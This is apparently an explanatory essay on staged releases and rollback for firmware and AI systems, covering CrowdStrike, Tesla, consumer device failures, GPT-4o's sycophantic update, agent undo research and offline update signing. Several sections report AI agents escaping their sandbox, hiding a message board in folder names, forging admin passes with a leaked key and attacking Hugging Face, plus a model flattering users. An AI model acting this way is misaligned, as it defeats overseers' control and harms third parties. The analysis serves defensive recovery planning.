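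In some products, rollback protection exists to restrict the owner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes firmware that makes the use of an AI chip depend on a licence, to help enforce export rules. An owner could evade the licence by installing older signed firmware that lacks the mechanism, so the design relies on an anti-rollback counter. For new chips, the factory can raise the counter before the sale. For chips already in use, the paper proposes asking owners to raise it when they install the new firmware, but owners who want to evade the licence have little reason to do so. The paper suggests that the chip could include the counter's value in its signed status reports, so that an inspector could see who had not complied.

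## Faulty updates across many devices

Rolling back a pump controller fixes the problem at only one pumping station. If the manufacturer sends version 8 to every controller of the same model on the same night, the sensor fault appears at hundreds of utilities at once, and there may be too few technicians to repair the controllers that can't recover automatically. Manufacturers can limit this risk by sending an update to a few devices first. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty file without this step, and about 8.5 million computers crashed.

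### How a staged release works

Suppose the manufacturer has 300,000 pump controllers in use. It could release version 8 as follows:

1. It sends version 8 to a first group of 3,000 controllers, chosen at random.
2. It waits three days while the controllers report whether they restarted, passed their health checks and kept running.
3. It compares their failure rate with that of controllers still running version 7.
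4. If the rate is above a limit set in advance, it stops the release and returns the first group to version 7.
5. Otherwise it sends version 8 to 30,000 controllers, waits again, and then updates the rest.

The size of the first group to receive an update determines which faults it is likely to reveal. If a fault affects each device independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n devices fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault that affects 1 device in 1,000 and a group of 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1 device in N requires about 3N devices.

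| Devices updated | Fault in 1 of 1,000 | Fault in 1 of 10,000 | Fault in 1 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 30,000 | Almost certain | 95% | 26% |
| 300,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain | 95% |

A fault that affects 1 in 1,000 controllers would break about 300 of them if everyone installed version 8 at once, but only about three in the first group. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 would probably go undetected in the first group, though it would break only about 30 controllers in the whole fleet.

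But one failure doesn't prove that the update is bad. Suppose that 1 controller in 3,000 fails during any update, for example because its memory is worn out. A manufacturer that updated 3,000 controllers first and stopped at the first failure would halt 63% of its good releases. If it stopped at three failures, it would halt only 8% of good releases, but it would catch the 1-in-1,000 fault just 76% of the time, even though the fault has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the group. If it updated 9,000 controllers first and stopped at seven failures, it would halt about 3% of good releases and catch the fault 95% of the time.

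Failures are also hard to count because a dead device sends no report. The manufacturer has to count the controllers that stop reporting after the update, including some that lost power or their network connection for unrelated reasons. The more controllers that stop reporting for unrelated reasons, the larger the first group has to be.

### What a first group misses

The formula assumes that the first group resembles the rest of the fleet. If version 8 disables every controller with an older memory chip, and the manufacturer tries it only on recent models, the trial will miss the fault however many devices it includes. Choosing devices at random helps, but a rare hardware version may still contribute only one or two. The manufacturer can instead test a fixed number of each hardware version. If a fault affects one in ten controllers of a rare version, testing 30 of them gives a 96% chance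 of seeing it.

Delayed faults are harder to catch. A large group helps reveal a fault that strikes at random, because many devices running for a short time add up to many hours of operation. Among 3,000 controllers, about 21 would show version 8's once-a-day sensor fault within ten minutes. Extra devices don't help reveal a fault that always takes seven weeks to appear, such as the overflowing millisecond counter. They also don't help with seasonal faults, since a trial in June doesn't expose the update to frost.

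A long wait is dangerous if the update closes a security hole. During the three days, 99% of the controllers would still have the hole, and attackers could study version 8 to find it. A manufacturer can reasonably shorten the wait to a few hours when attackers are already using the hole. Skipping the wait is much harder to justify, because many of the worst faults appear within minutes.

### The CrowdStrike outage

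CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. Customers could delay new versions of the program, but the company also sent small data files describing new attack methods, and these went to everyone without a staged release. According to CrowdStrike's own review, it released a faulty data file for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and replaced it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

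CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, traced the crashes to a mismatch between the file's format, which had 21 fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files of this type had worked since March because they accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read a twenty-first value. One of the new entries in July required a specific value there, so the program read memory beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool also contained a mistake and had passed the file.

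Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet downloaded it. The others loaded Falcon early in each startup, read the faulty file again and usually crashed before they could fetch the replacement. Microsoft said some virtual machines in its cloud recovered after as many as 15 restarts, probably because they eventually downloaded the new file in time. For many other computers, someone had to start the computer in a limited repair mode, delete the file and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed its 48-digit recovery key.

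Microsoft released a tool that performed the repair from a USB stick, but staff still had to take the stick to each computer. If all 8.5 million computers had each needed 15 minutes of work, the total would have been about 2.1 million hours. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

Sending the file to 1,000 computers first and waiting 15 minutes would very probably have been enough to catch the fault, because the crashes came quickly and were not rare. Customers who had chosen to stay one version behind got little protection, because that choice applied only to the program and not to its data files. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive. Manufacturers should treat other data the same way, including new weights for models like the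 pump's fault detector. Automatically returning to the last working file would also have helped, much as A/B slots do for firmware.

### Four consumer failures in 2026

The Philips Hue Bridge Pro is a hub that connects smart lights to a home network. In late June, *Don't update! Hue Bridge Pro users warn about smart home hub bricking* (McNeal, 2026) described hubs that stopped responding after an update and showed only a red light. The suspected version had been rolling out since 4 June. Neither a restart nor a reset revived the hubs, so the company could not repair them remotely. It replaced them for free, according to *Philips offers free replacements after update bricked smart lighting hubs* (Chen, 2026), but owners had to set up the new hub from scratch. T3's *Philips Hue update breaks Hue Bridge Pro for some users* notes that the hub had no backup function at the time.

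Android Authority's *There's finally a fix for this device-killing smart home glitch* (2026) reported on 14 July that a corrected version was rolling out. The release notes for that version describe a fault that could leave a hub in an "unrecoverable state". The company counted fewer than 100 failed hubs worldwide. If 200,000 hubs were in use, which is only a guess, the fault affected fewer than 1 in 2,000. At that rate, the first 3,000 hubs to get the faulty update would have had up to a 78% chance of including at least one failure.

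Samsung refrigerators stopped cooling on 22 September after their owners accepted an update through the SmartThings app. It was just before South Korea's Chuseok holiday, and many families had stocked up on food. TechRadar's *'I'll have to throw away all the holiday food I bought'* reports that restarting the refrigerators, registering them again in the app and rolling back the software all failed, so an engineer had to visit. Some owners were told to wait until 1 or even 7 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's disastrous firmware update bricks refrigerators ahead of South Korean holiday*.

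Samsung then sent out emergency repair teams. *삼성 스마트싱스 먹통, 다른 가전으로 확산?* (이) reports that the company said on 28 September it had dealt with more than 97% of affected customers before the holiday ended. Samsung has not said how many refrigerators failed. *"다 버려야 하나" 추석 직전 날벼락…진화 나선 삼전* (정) put the number reported by 23 September in the hundreds, while Tom's Hardware wrote of thousands of users. Without a total, the 97% shows that the repairs were fairly quick but gives little indication of how widespread the failure was.

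Some ASRock graphics cards failed after their owners manually installed a firmware update. The chip maker AMD had issued new firmware to fix possible security holes, and ASRock offered it for ten card models as version 1.0.5. Tom's Hardware's *ASRock quietly rolls out new firmware after disastrous previous update* reports that several owners of cards in two series, the RX 7900 XT and XTX, could no longer start their computers. Some revived the card with an external programmer, which writes firmware directly to the memory chip. ASRock withdrew version 1.0.5 and issued 1.0.6 without listing what had changed. It is unclear whether every owner will get a free repair. A user in Japan was told that the warranty covered the damage, while a European user whose warranty had expired was reportedly referred by ASRock to warranty service.

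Eight Sleep makes mattress covers that heat and cool a bed with water from a small hub. Complaints about dead hubs began in October, according to Xataka's *Una actualización de software deja KO algunas fundas inteligentes de colchones*. Engadget's *Eight Sleep is replacing older smart bed hubs* reports that the company sent changes to the affected models over the internet to reduce further failures, and offered free repairs or replacements even to owners whose warranty had expired. The offer included hubs that still worked, which the remote changes may have protected, but there is no sign that the changes revived dead ones. One owner complained of a two-week wait.

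The causes are not equally well established:

| Device | Confirmed by the company | Reported by users |
|---|---|---|
| Hue Bridge Pro | An update triggered the failures | Restarting and resetting did not help |
| Samsung refrigerators | Test software reached customers by mistake, and new firmware fixed the fault | Technicians replaced main circuit boards, and a dryer failed after an update too |
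| ASRock graphics cards | No cause | Version 1.0.5 stopped the cards from starting |
| Eight Sleep hubs | A firmware issue in some Hubs 3 and 4 | The latest update started the trouble, and hubs became hot before they failed |

Samsung denies that the update caused faults in any appliance other than refrigerators. NewsX's *Samsung's Software Woes Go Beyond Phones* repeats reports that circuit boards were replaced, which seem to conflict with Samsung's statement to 이 that the hardware was sound. Both could be true, because swapping a board may be the quickest way to replace the firmware stored on it. In Eight Sleep's case, an older firmware mistake could have damaged the hubs gradually, and owners would naturally blame the latest update.

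A staged release might not have protected Samsung's customers, because the system that decides who receives which file sent them software the company never meant them to have. Samsung could guard against this by signing test versions with a separate key that customers' refrigerators reject. Cooling could also run on a separate small controller that keeps working when the smart functions fail. ASRock, by contrast, offered a file for download and may have had no automatic reports of how the installations went. It could have tested each card model itself and published the file for a few models at a time.

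### What the law requires of manufacturers

Carmakers face the most specific rule on recovery, UN Regulation 156, which covers vehicle software updates and has been in force internationally since January 2021. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The vehicle may start an update only when it has enough power to complete both the update and a possible recovery. The manufacturer must also check that the update suits the hardware and software of each target vehicle, which should catch some of the faults that affect rare versions. In the European Union, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

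The option of a safe state weakens this protection for the owner, because a parked car that will not drive may be safe but still needs a tow truck. The recovery rule covers updates that fail or stop partway. An update that installs correctly but causes a fault a week later would instead fall under the manufacturer's general safety duties.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other products with digital parts, such as smart refrigerators, lighting hubs and industrial controllers. It requires manufacturers to provide free security updates without delay, normally for at least five years. Where suitable, products must install these updates automatically by default, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. Manufacturers should also separate security updates from new features where technically feasible. With separate updates, the pump utility could install the login repair without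 the change that broke the tank sensor.

The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its duties apply in steps. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The requirements for updates and product design apply from 11 December 2027. They generally do not cover products placed on the market before that date unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. They did not yet apply to any of the four companies when their devices failed.

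Neither law requires a staged release. The Cyber Resilience Act could even discourage one, because a manufacturer might read "without delay" as ruling out a trial. Automatic updates also spread a mistake faster. Waiting hours or a few days seems compatible with the Act's purpose, since owners gain little from a fix that disables their device, but the Act doesn't specify how many days a manufacturer may wait.

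The Act also requires that users can reset a product to its original state, unless the manufacturer has agreed otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. This requirement, part of the Act's rules on secure default settings, doesn't oblige the manufacturer to keep a working copy of earlier firmware on the device. A typical factory reset erases the owner's settings and leaves the current firmware in place.

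## Returning an AI system to an earlier version

Restoring a model's old weights may not bring back an AI system's old behaviour, just as a factory reset that keeps the current firmware does not bring back a device's. The AI system's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the software around the model, the tools it may use and the notes it has stored. Even a complete rollback affects only the owner's system, so it can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

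### What has to go back together

Suppose the water utility replaces its fault detector with an agent that can also stop a pump, and the agent starts stopping healthy pumps. The utility restores the old weights but forgets to withdraw the permission to stop pumps, which nobody had tested with the old model. The old model always raised a false alarm on cold mornings. This did no harm when it could only send a warning, but now each false alarm stops a pump.

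The table lists the parts that an owner can easily leave behind when restoring old weights.

| Part left at the new version | What can go wrong with the old weights |
|---|---|
| System instructions, the text that the developer gives the model before each task | They may refer to tools the old model can't use, or correct a fault it never had |
| Surrounding software, which passes messages to the model and carries out its requests | It may expect answers in a format the old model doesn't produce |
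| Tool permissions | The old model can take actions that nobody tested it with |
| Stored memory | The old model reads and may follow notes that the faulty version wrote |
| Firmware, if the model runs in a device | Sensor readings may arrive at a different rate or scale |

Including the weights, the system has six parts. If each has an old and a new version, there are 2^6 = 64 possible combinations, and the developer has probably tested only two, all old and all new. Mixed combinations can behave very differently, as OpenAI saw when it ran the models from the Hugging Face break-in with the released product's instructions and software.

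The simplest precaution is to record the exact version of every part at each release and restore them as a set. Permissions are an exception. The owner may have withdrawn some for security reasons since the old release, so it is safer to restore only those that are still allowed. Restoring an old copy of the memory is also a problem, because it deletes useful notes that people have added since.

### Tesla's driver-assistance release, October 2021

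Tesla described its withdrawal of a faulty test release to the US road safety regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021):

- **Saturday 23 October:** Late in the day, Tesla sent firmware version 2021.36.5.2 to cars in the limited test programme for its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software.
- **Sunday 24 October:** In the morning, customers began reporting false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. Within hours Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars it switched off the two features, went back to the nearest available version, or did both. By evening its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a correction.
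- **Monday 25 October:** After testing overnight, Tesla released version 2021.36.5.3 and switched the features back on in cars that installed it.
- **Tuesday 26 October:** Tesla decided to file a recall, which covered 11,728 vehicles.

The fault was in the software around the neural networks that interpret the car's video. When a car woke from a standby mode with one of its two chips asleep, the chips could lose communication. The networks then ran less consistently and sometimes misjudged the speed of other vehicles, which triggered the warnings and the brakes. Restoring an older version of the networks alone would probably not have helped, because the communication fault would have remained.

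Tesla did not explain in the filing why its tests had missed the fault, saying only that the fault needed a certain sequence of events. Perhaps the tests always began with both chips awake and so did not trigger it. Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related, about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, a first group of 1,000 cars would have had about a 96% chance of producing at least one report. The test programme partly served as such a group, because it kept the release away from the rest of Tesla's customers.

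Switching off emergency braking was a reasonable stopgap, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. However, the change also left drivers without the feature in a real emergency. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the fault. Every affected car had the corrected version or a later one by 12 November.

Tesla still needed to issue a recall despite the quick repair. The regulator, as quoted by InsideEVs, requires a recall notice whenever a manufacturer uses an over-the-air update to mitigate an unreasonable safety risk. The regulator received Tesla's report on 29 October, four days after the correction went out, according to *Unexpected activation of automatic emergency brake* (2021).

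### The flattering GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The company watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

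Sunday's patch paired the faulty weights with corrected instructions, which was a new combination. This was a sensible emergency measure because OpenAI could change the instructions much faster than the model. But operators should remove such a patch once they restore the old weights. Otherwise the old model runs under instructions written to restrain a different model, and might become needlessly blunt.

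Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI gave this more weight than the testers' doubts.

A larger trial would probably not have caught the fault. Testing on more devices helps to reveal a rare crash, but flattery was common, and it looked like a success in the trial because many users enjoyed it. OpenAI needed a different measurement, and it has since added tests for flattery to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when other measurements look good.

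The problem came from training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this effect, just as testing the old weights and new permissions separately would not have protected the utility's pumps.

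### A rebuilt server and the same agents

OpenAI's July 2026 server rebuild repaired the damage but left its causes in place. After agents took over the package server, the company took it offline on 5 July and then replaced it with a rebuilt server that had tighter settings. The company removed a password that many sandboxes had shared, blocked the flaw that had let agents become administrators, and limited the kinds of request they could send. The rebuild also erased the agents' message board as a side effect.

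According to the event log in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the rebuilt server came online at 01:16 Universal Time on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed later that day. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the server came online. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board. They wrote messages in folder names, where previously they had left notes in files.

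At least two causes had survived. The server software still contained flaws that OpenAI didn't know about, so a clean installation brought them back. The agents' habits also survived, because they were in the model's weights, not on the server. OpenAI had trained these agents while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. The agents could no longer use the erased messages, but they had probably learned that such a server was worth exploiting.

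Old files also caused trouble later. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a signing key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging passes, all of which earlier agents had left in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read. The new agents used them to make themselves administrators again. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have kept the new agents out, because they could use the key to create a new pass whenever they needed one.

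OpenAI could have handled the restoration better by first investigating how the agents got in and why they wanted to. It could have kept the tests stopped until it had read the message board and identified which models had learned to use it. That would have delayed its research, but it might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face's servers.

### Quarantining a model's weights

After the break-in, OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage, meaning it stopped running the model and restricted access to the files. According to the technical report, the company had shut down work with that family of models and locked the weights by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped training and running both the main model and models derived from it. It moved the family's saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations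 and began changing the encryption keys.

Quarantine stops staff from starting the model by accident or giving it to another team. Unlike deletion, it preserves the weights for study, and OpenAI can reverse it if the model turns out to be safe under better controls. If a model has already broken out of its sandbox, these are good reasons to quarantine it before the investigation is finished.

However, quarantine works only on copies the company can find. OpenAI found and shut down another saved version on 29 July, six days after it had reportedly locked the rest. That version had seen little use, which probably made it easier to miss. New encryption keys also cannot protect a copy that someone took earlier together with the old key.

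Other models can cause the same trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents that reused the abandoned signing key on 19 July ran another model. A company can also recreate the problem by repeating the training that produced it. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common during one of the training runs that produced the quarantined model, partly because they had earned rewards. Returning to a version saved early in that run might give a better-behaved model, but further training with the same rewards would probably produce the same behavior.

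### What stays changed after a rollback

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded its earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Returning an AI system to an earlier version does not undo the theft of its weights, because the thief's copy keeps working whatever version the developer runs. It also does not undo the effects of a message that somebody has read. An agent that sent the police a false tip can delete it from its outbox or send a correction, but an officer may already have acted on it.

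A developer usually lacks the authority to restore data that its AI system changed on someone else's computer. In July, OpenAI's staff could remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on the company's own server, but only Hugging Face could replace the passwords and keys that the agents had taken from it. The agents had also copied private data into public datasets, and removing those datasets does not delete any copies that people had already downloaded.

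People's reliance on a model is harder to see. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that it had come to recognise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Restoring the old version did not undo any decisions users had made with the flattering version's encouragement, such as quitting a job. A rollback can also upset users who depended on the withdrawn version, even if its behaviour was bad for them.

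### How well can agents undo their actions?

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use, from 20 collections, by how far someone could undo a successful action.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the tool only reads | 333 |
| Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action with an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | 18 |
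| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| Irreversible | Not possible | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are labeled irreversible and 15% fully restorable. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. One of the two authors reviewed a selection of 148 labels, again with AI suggestions. He agreed with 75 and chose a more severe class for 67. The true share of irreversible tools could therefore be higher, but the review was not independent.

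Restoring a saved copy can erase work done after the copy was made. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a person then edited it, and the test software undid the agent's edit by restoring the whole saved file. This erased the person's work in all eight tests. Merging the changes instead removed the agent's edit and kept the person's when they were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the software left the file as it was for someone to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started.

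Faults in the middle of a task are another difficulty. Suppose an agent orders a pump seal, the supplier accepts the order, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the utility gets two seals. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fault on 12 tasks in simulated business systems. Two small open models completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete.

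Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did worse, with a recovery rate of about 21% with plain retrying. The remedy was mostly on the server, which can recognise and ignore a repeated request if every request carries an identifier. Only three of the 12 tasks used services that did this, and adding identifiers raised recovery to 33%. When Sah and colleagues made all the services filter out repeats, it rose to 97%. A local log kept by the agent's own software hardly helped, because it could not show whether the distant server had made the change.

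Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. The next table shows the commercial models' recovery rates on four of the tasks, again counting only cases they could complete without a fault.

| When the fault occurs | Plain retry | Check the result, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything changes | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, with the confirmation lost | 43% | 75% |

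The 26% came entirely from one task, in which the agent could see what had already happened and had a way to finish the job. In the other three tasks, it either could not see enough or could not repair what it found. With so few tasks, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap in results between an untouched system and a half-changed one is large. Sah and colleagues left out recovery by snapshot, the closest equivalent of a firmware rollback, partly because an agent can't take a snapshot of someone else's cloud or payment service.

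Rollback works better when everything that changed is under the agent's control. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a design that restores the conversation and tools to their state at the start of the interrupted step, then repeats only that step. After tool failures late in a task, two variants completed 27 and 29 of 30 goals for each type of failure. One of them used about 20% less energy per completed goal than restarting the whole task.

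An agent that forgets everything in a rollback may repeat its mistake, so *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) restores the agent's working environment but keeps notes on what failed. In one example, an agent kept trying to read a file with programs that its computer didn't have. A reviewing program stopped it and rolled it back, and it then succeeded with basic commands. The rollback helped by clearing four failed attempts from the agent's context. There was no harmful change to reverse, and the agent might have succeeded just by changing its approach. The notes need checking, because an agent could use them to preserve a way out of its sandbox, much as OpenAI's agents used their message board.

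The owner can require approval before any action that nobody can undo. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to records of earlier agent runs. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a specific action, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have paused 18. The stricter rule would have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, only nine more than the simpler one. But the difference in attacks caught depended entirely on treating web browsing as a possible way to leak data, and the records came from one older model.

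### Is it worth keeping old versions ready?

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it still had the previous one. Otherwise, the company would have had to rely on the changed instructions while it trained a replacement. Few faults in a model's training are as easy to find and repair as the one Tesla wrote a correction for in a day.

Storing old weights is cheap for a large developer. Ten old versions of a 3.6-terabyte model would fit on two or three large hard drives. Keeping one ready to run at short notice costs much more, because the developer has to load the weights on enough specialised processors to serve every customer. A developer that can accept a rollback that takes about a day can instead keep the old version running on a few machines and move the rest over gradually. Storage is a bigger problem in an embedded device, which may not have room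 for a second model.

Old models also have known weaknesses. People have had longer to find phrases that get them to ignore their safety training, and an attacker could exploit a return to an old model much as they could exploit a return to old firmware. Developers should therefore let only authorised staff restore a retired version, and test it against current attacks first. They also have to protect each stored copy from theft.

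An old version of a model can be unusable even if its weights are intact, because other software may depend on the new version. A customer may have built a program around a feature that only the new model has, or adjusted its instructions to suit how the new model behaves. The longer the new version has been in use, the more of these programs a rollback will break. Developers can find some of the problems before an emergency by occasionally running the old version with current software.

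A sensible compromise is to keep the last complete release ready to run for some weeks after its replacement arrives, then move it to restricted storage. Weeks are better than days because a fault like flattery doesn't cause a crash, and the next one could take longer to notice than the one in April 2025. As a cheaper fallback, the water utility can switch the agent off and use an alarm that sounds when vibration passes a fixed limit. The alarm will miss some failing pumps, but it can't shut down a healthy pump by mistake.

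## Updating and restoring devices that are kept offline

A disconnected pump controller cannot download anything, so a technician has to bring in each new firmware version. The utility can return to an old version only if someone has already saved an accessible copy. Between visits, the controller lacks the manufacturer's latest fixes. It can check who made the firmware on a memory stick, but it cannot tell by itself whether a newer version exists.

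### One update from manufacturer to pump

Suppose the controller runs version 8, and version 9 corrects the tank sensor fault. The new version would travel as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds version 9 and lists the hardware, modem firmware and model weights that it works with.
2. Its staff test the build on a few controllers that they keep for the purpose.
3. They sign the file's hash, size and version number with private keys stored away from the download server, so that someone who breaks into the server can't sign firmware.
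4. The utility downloads the package, checks it at the transfer station and tries it on a spare controller.
5. A technician carries it to the pumping station, where the controller verifies the signature, the hardware type and the version number before starting the new firmware.
6. The controller installs version 9 in its spare slot during a planned stop, and version 8 stays in the other slot.
7. The technician confirms that version 9 is running and takes a record of it back to the office.

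The utility needs its own trial in step 4 because the manufacturer has probably never run the utility's control program. Stouffer and colleagues warn that a patch can remove a vulnerability but create a greater risk to production or safety. They also advise checking a device's settings after an update, because the update may have turned a disabled feature back on. If the controller still contains its modem, an update that turned the modem back on would end the isolation.

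A technician updating an offline device can easily skip the last step, because the installation may be reported as successful before the updated applications have been started. *Offline Updates*, part of the documentation for a Linux-based system for embedded devices, lists the result codes of a program that installs updates from a USB drive. One code means that the installation succeeded but that someone must run another command to start the updated applications.

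### What to keep for a later rollback

The utility should put together a recovery kit for the station before it needs one:

- complete firmware files for the current and previous versions, with matching files for the modem, the motor drive and the fault-detecting model, and a copy of the control program and settings
- the public keys that verify the firmware, the controller's passwords and the recovery key for any encrypted disk, but never the manufacturer's private signing key
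- a laptop with programming software that still works with the older version, the right cable, and an external programmer in case the controller won't start
- a record of the installed version, its hash, the value of the anti-rollback counter and the date of the last change

Without the record, staff may find out too late that the kit is useless. For example, if the counter is at 3, the controller will reject the stored copy of version 7 unless the manufacturer has signed an exception.

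How close the kit has to be depends on how long the station can do without its controller. Stouffer and colleagues call this limit the recovery time objective and note that it may justify buying spares. If the tank holds 240 cubic metres and customers use 20 an hour, it runs dry in 12 hours. Unless staff can run the pumps by hand, they have to fetch the kit and finish the repair within that time. If a replacement controller takes three weeks to arrive, the utility needs to keep a spare.

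The kit would also be useful to an intruder because it contains old firmware with known flaws. At a station protected by a padlock, the passwords should stay at the office. Staff should also practise a restoration on the spare controller. Where a full test isn't possible, Stouffer and colleagues advise at least verifying the backups' integrity.

### Why the controller can't recognise the newest version

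The signature on version 8 stays valid after version 9 is released, so it can't show whether version 8 is still current. A connected device can check the manufacturer's server for the latest version. An offline controller can verify that a package is newer than the version it already has, but not that it is the latest.

The Update Framework, a widely used design for secure software updates, is meant to deal with freeze attacks, among other problems. Its documentation describes these as attacks in which an attacker keeps presenting the same old files so that a device can't detect newer ones. At a pumping station, a technician can cause the same problem by using last quarter's memory stick by mistake.

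### Version numbers and expiry dates

Uptane, a version of the framework for vehicles, has carmakers and their suppliers sign short statements about the firmware. There are four kinds:

- The root statement lists the keys that may sign the other statements.
- The targets statement gives the hash and size of each firmware file, and usually a release counter, which works like the security number described earlier.
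- The snapshot statement lists the current versions of the targets statements, so an attacker can't mix old and new ones.
- The timestamp statement shows whether anything has changed.

Every statement has a version number and an expiry date. A device stores the last version number it accepted and rejects anything lower, which stops most downgrade attacks. It also rejects expired statements, which catches old ones the device has never seen.

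Uptane also divides the signing between two servers. People sign the descriptions of firmware files with offline keys. An automated server called the Director uses online keys to sign a list of what each vehicle should install. The car's main computer installs a file only if its signed description matches the Director's list. An attacker who takes over only the Director therefore can't make that computer accept new malicious firmware, or a file with a lower release counter. Uptane allows slower chips in the car to check only the Director's list, which leaves them open to malicious firmware if someone steals the Director's key.

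If statements expire after 30 days and the device's clock is right, any statement the device accepts is at most 30 days old. The manufacturer could still have released something newer in that time, so a shorter expiry period gives better protection. Uptane's example periods are a year for root statements and a day for the Director's other statements.

An update that takes three days to get through the transfer station and out to the pump will arrive too late if its signed statement expires after one day. *Offline Signing Keys*, from Toradex, which makes small industrial computers that can use Uptane, suggests having targets statements expire after about 30 days if all updates travel over the network. It says customers who carry updates by hand may prefer a much longer period.

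The manufacturer's signed statement of which firmware is current may not need to stay valid for the whole time between service visits to an offline device. If the manufacturer signs a new statement every week and the technician downloads it just before the trip, a validity period of 30 days is enough, even with 90 days between visits. A manufacturer that signs only when it releases firmware has to allow for the longest gap between releases, perhaps a year, and so loses most of the protection against outdated firmware.

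Signing again every week when nothing has changed is a nuisance. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, calls these regular renewals by far the most controversial part of the framework and says they address a fairly narrow threat. The threat seems broader for a device that is visited four times a year. But renewals also make the device depend on the manufacturer. If the company closes, its statements will expire, and the controller will not reinstall even the last good version.

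Key changes also complicate updates for offline devices. Each new root statement must be signed with both the old and new keys, and a device processes these statements one at a time, in order. If a controller last received root statement 3, the memory stick must contain statements 4, 5 and 6, even if only number 6 is current.

### Keeping the clock right

If the controller's clock is too far ahead, every valid statement looks expired and the controller can't update, while a clock too far behind makes expired statements look valid. Ordinary drift is harmless, since an error of 20 parts per million adds up to about ten minutes a year. Dangerous errors occur when a dead battery resets the clock or somebody changes it deliberately.

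Uptane devices don't accept a time earlier than one they have already seen from the same source. This limits how far back an attacker can set the clock, but it doesn't give the device the correct time. Uptane also advises against relying on GPS for the time, because attackers can fake civilian GPS signals.

The technician could set the clock from a laptop, but malware on the laptop could then set it too. It is safer for the controller to generate a random number, which the technician sends to a time server from outside the station. The server signs a reply containing that number and the current time. An attacker can't reuse an old reply because it would contain a different number. Uptane allows a device to send a token to its time source in this way. The manufacturer could include the number of its newest release in the same reply, which would give the controller a record of what was current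 that day. This method requires an extra exchange of data on every visit.

### A genuine package from March

Suppose the controller runs version 7, and the last statement it accepted was number 40. On 1 March the manufacturer releases version 8 with statement 41, which is valid for 30 days. By 1 June the current statement is number 44, which lists version 9. That day a technician arrives with a memory stick prepared in March.

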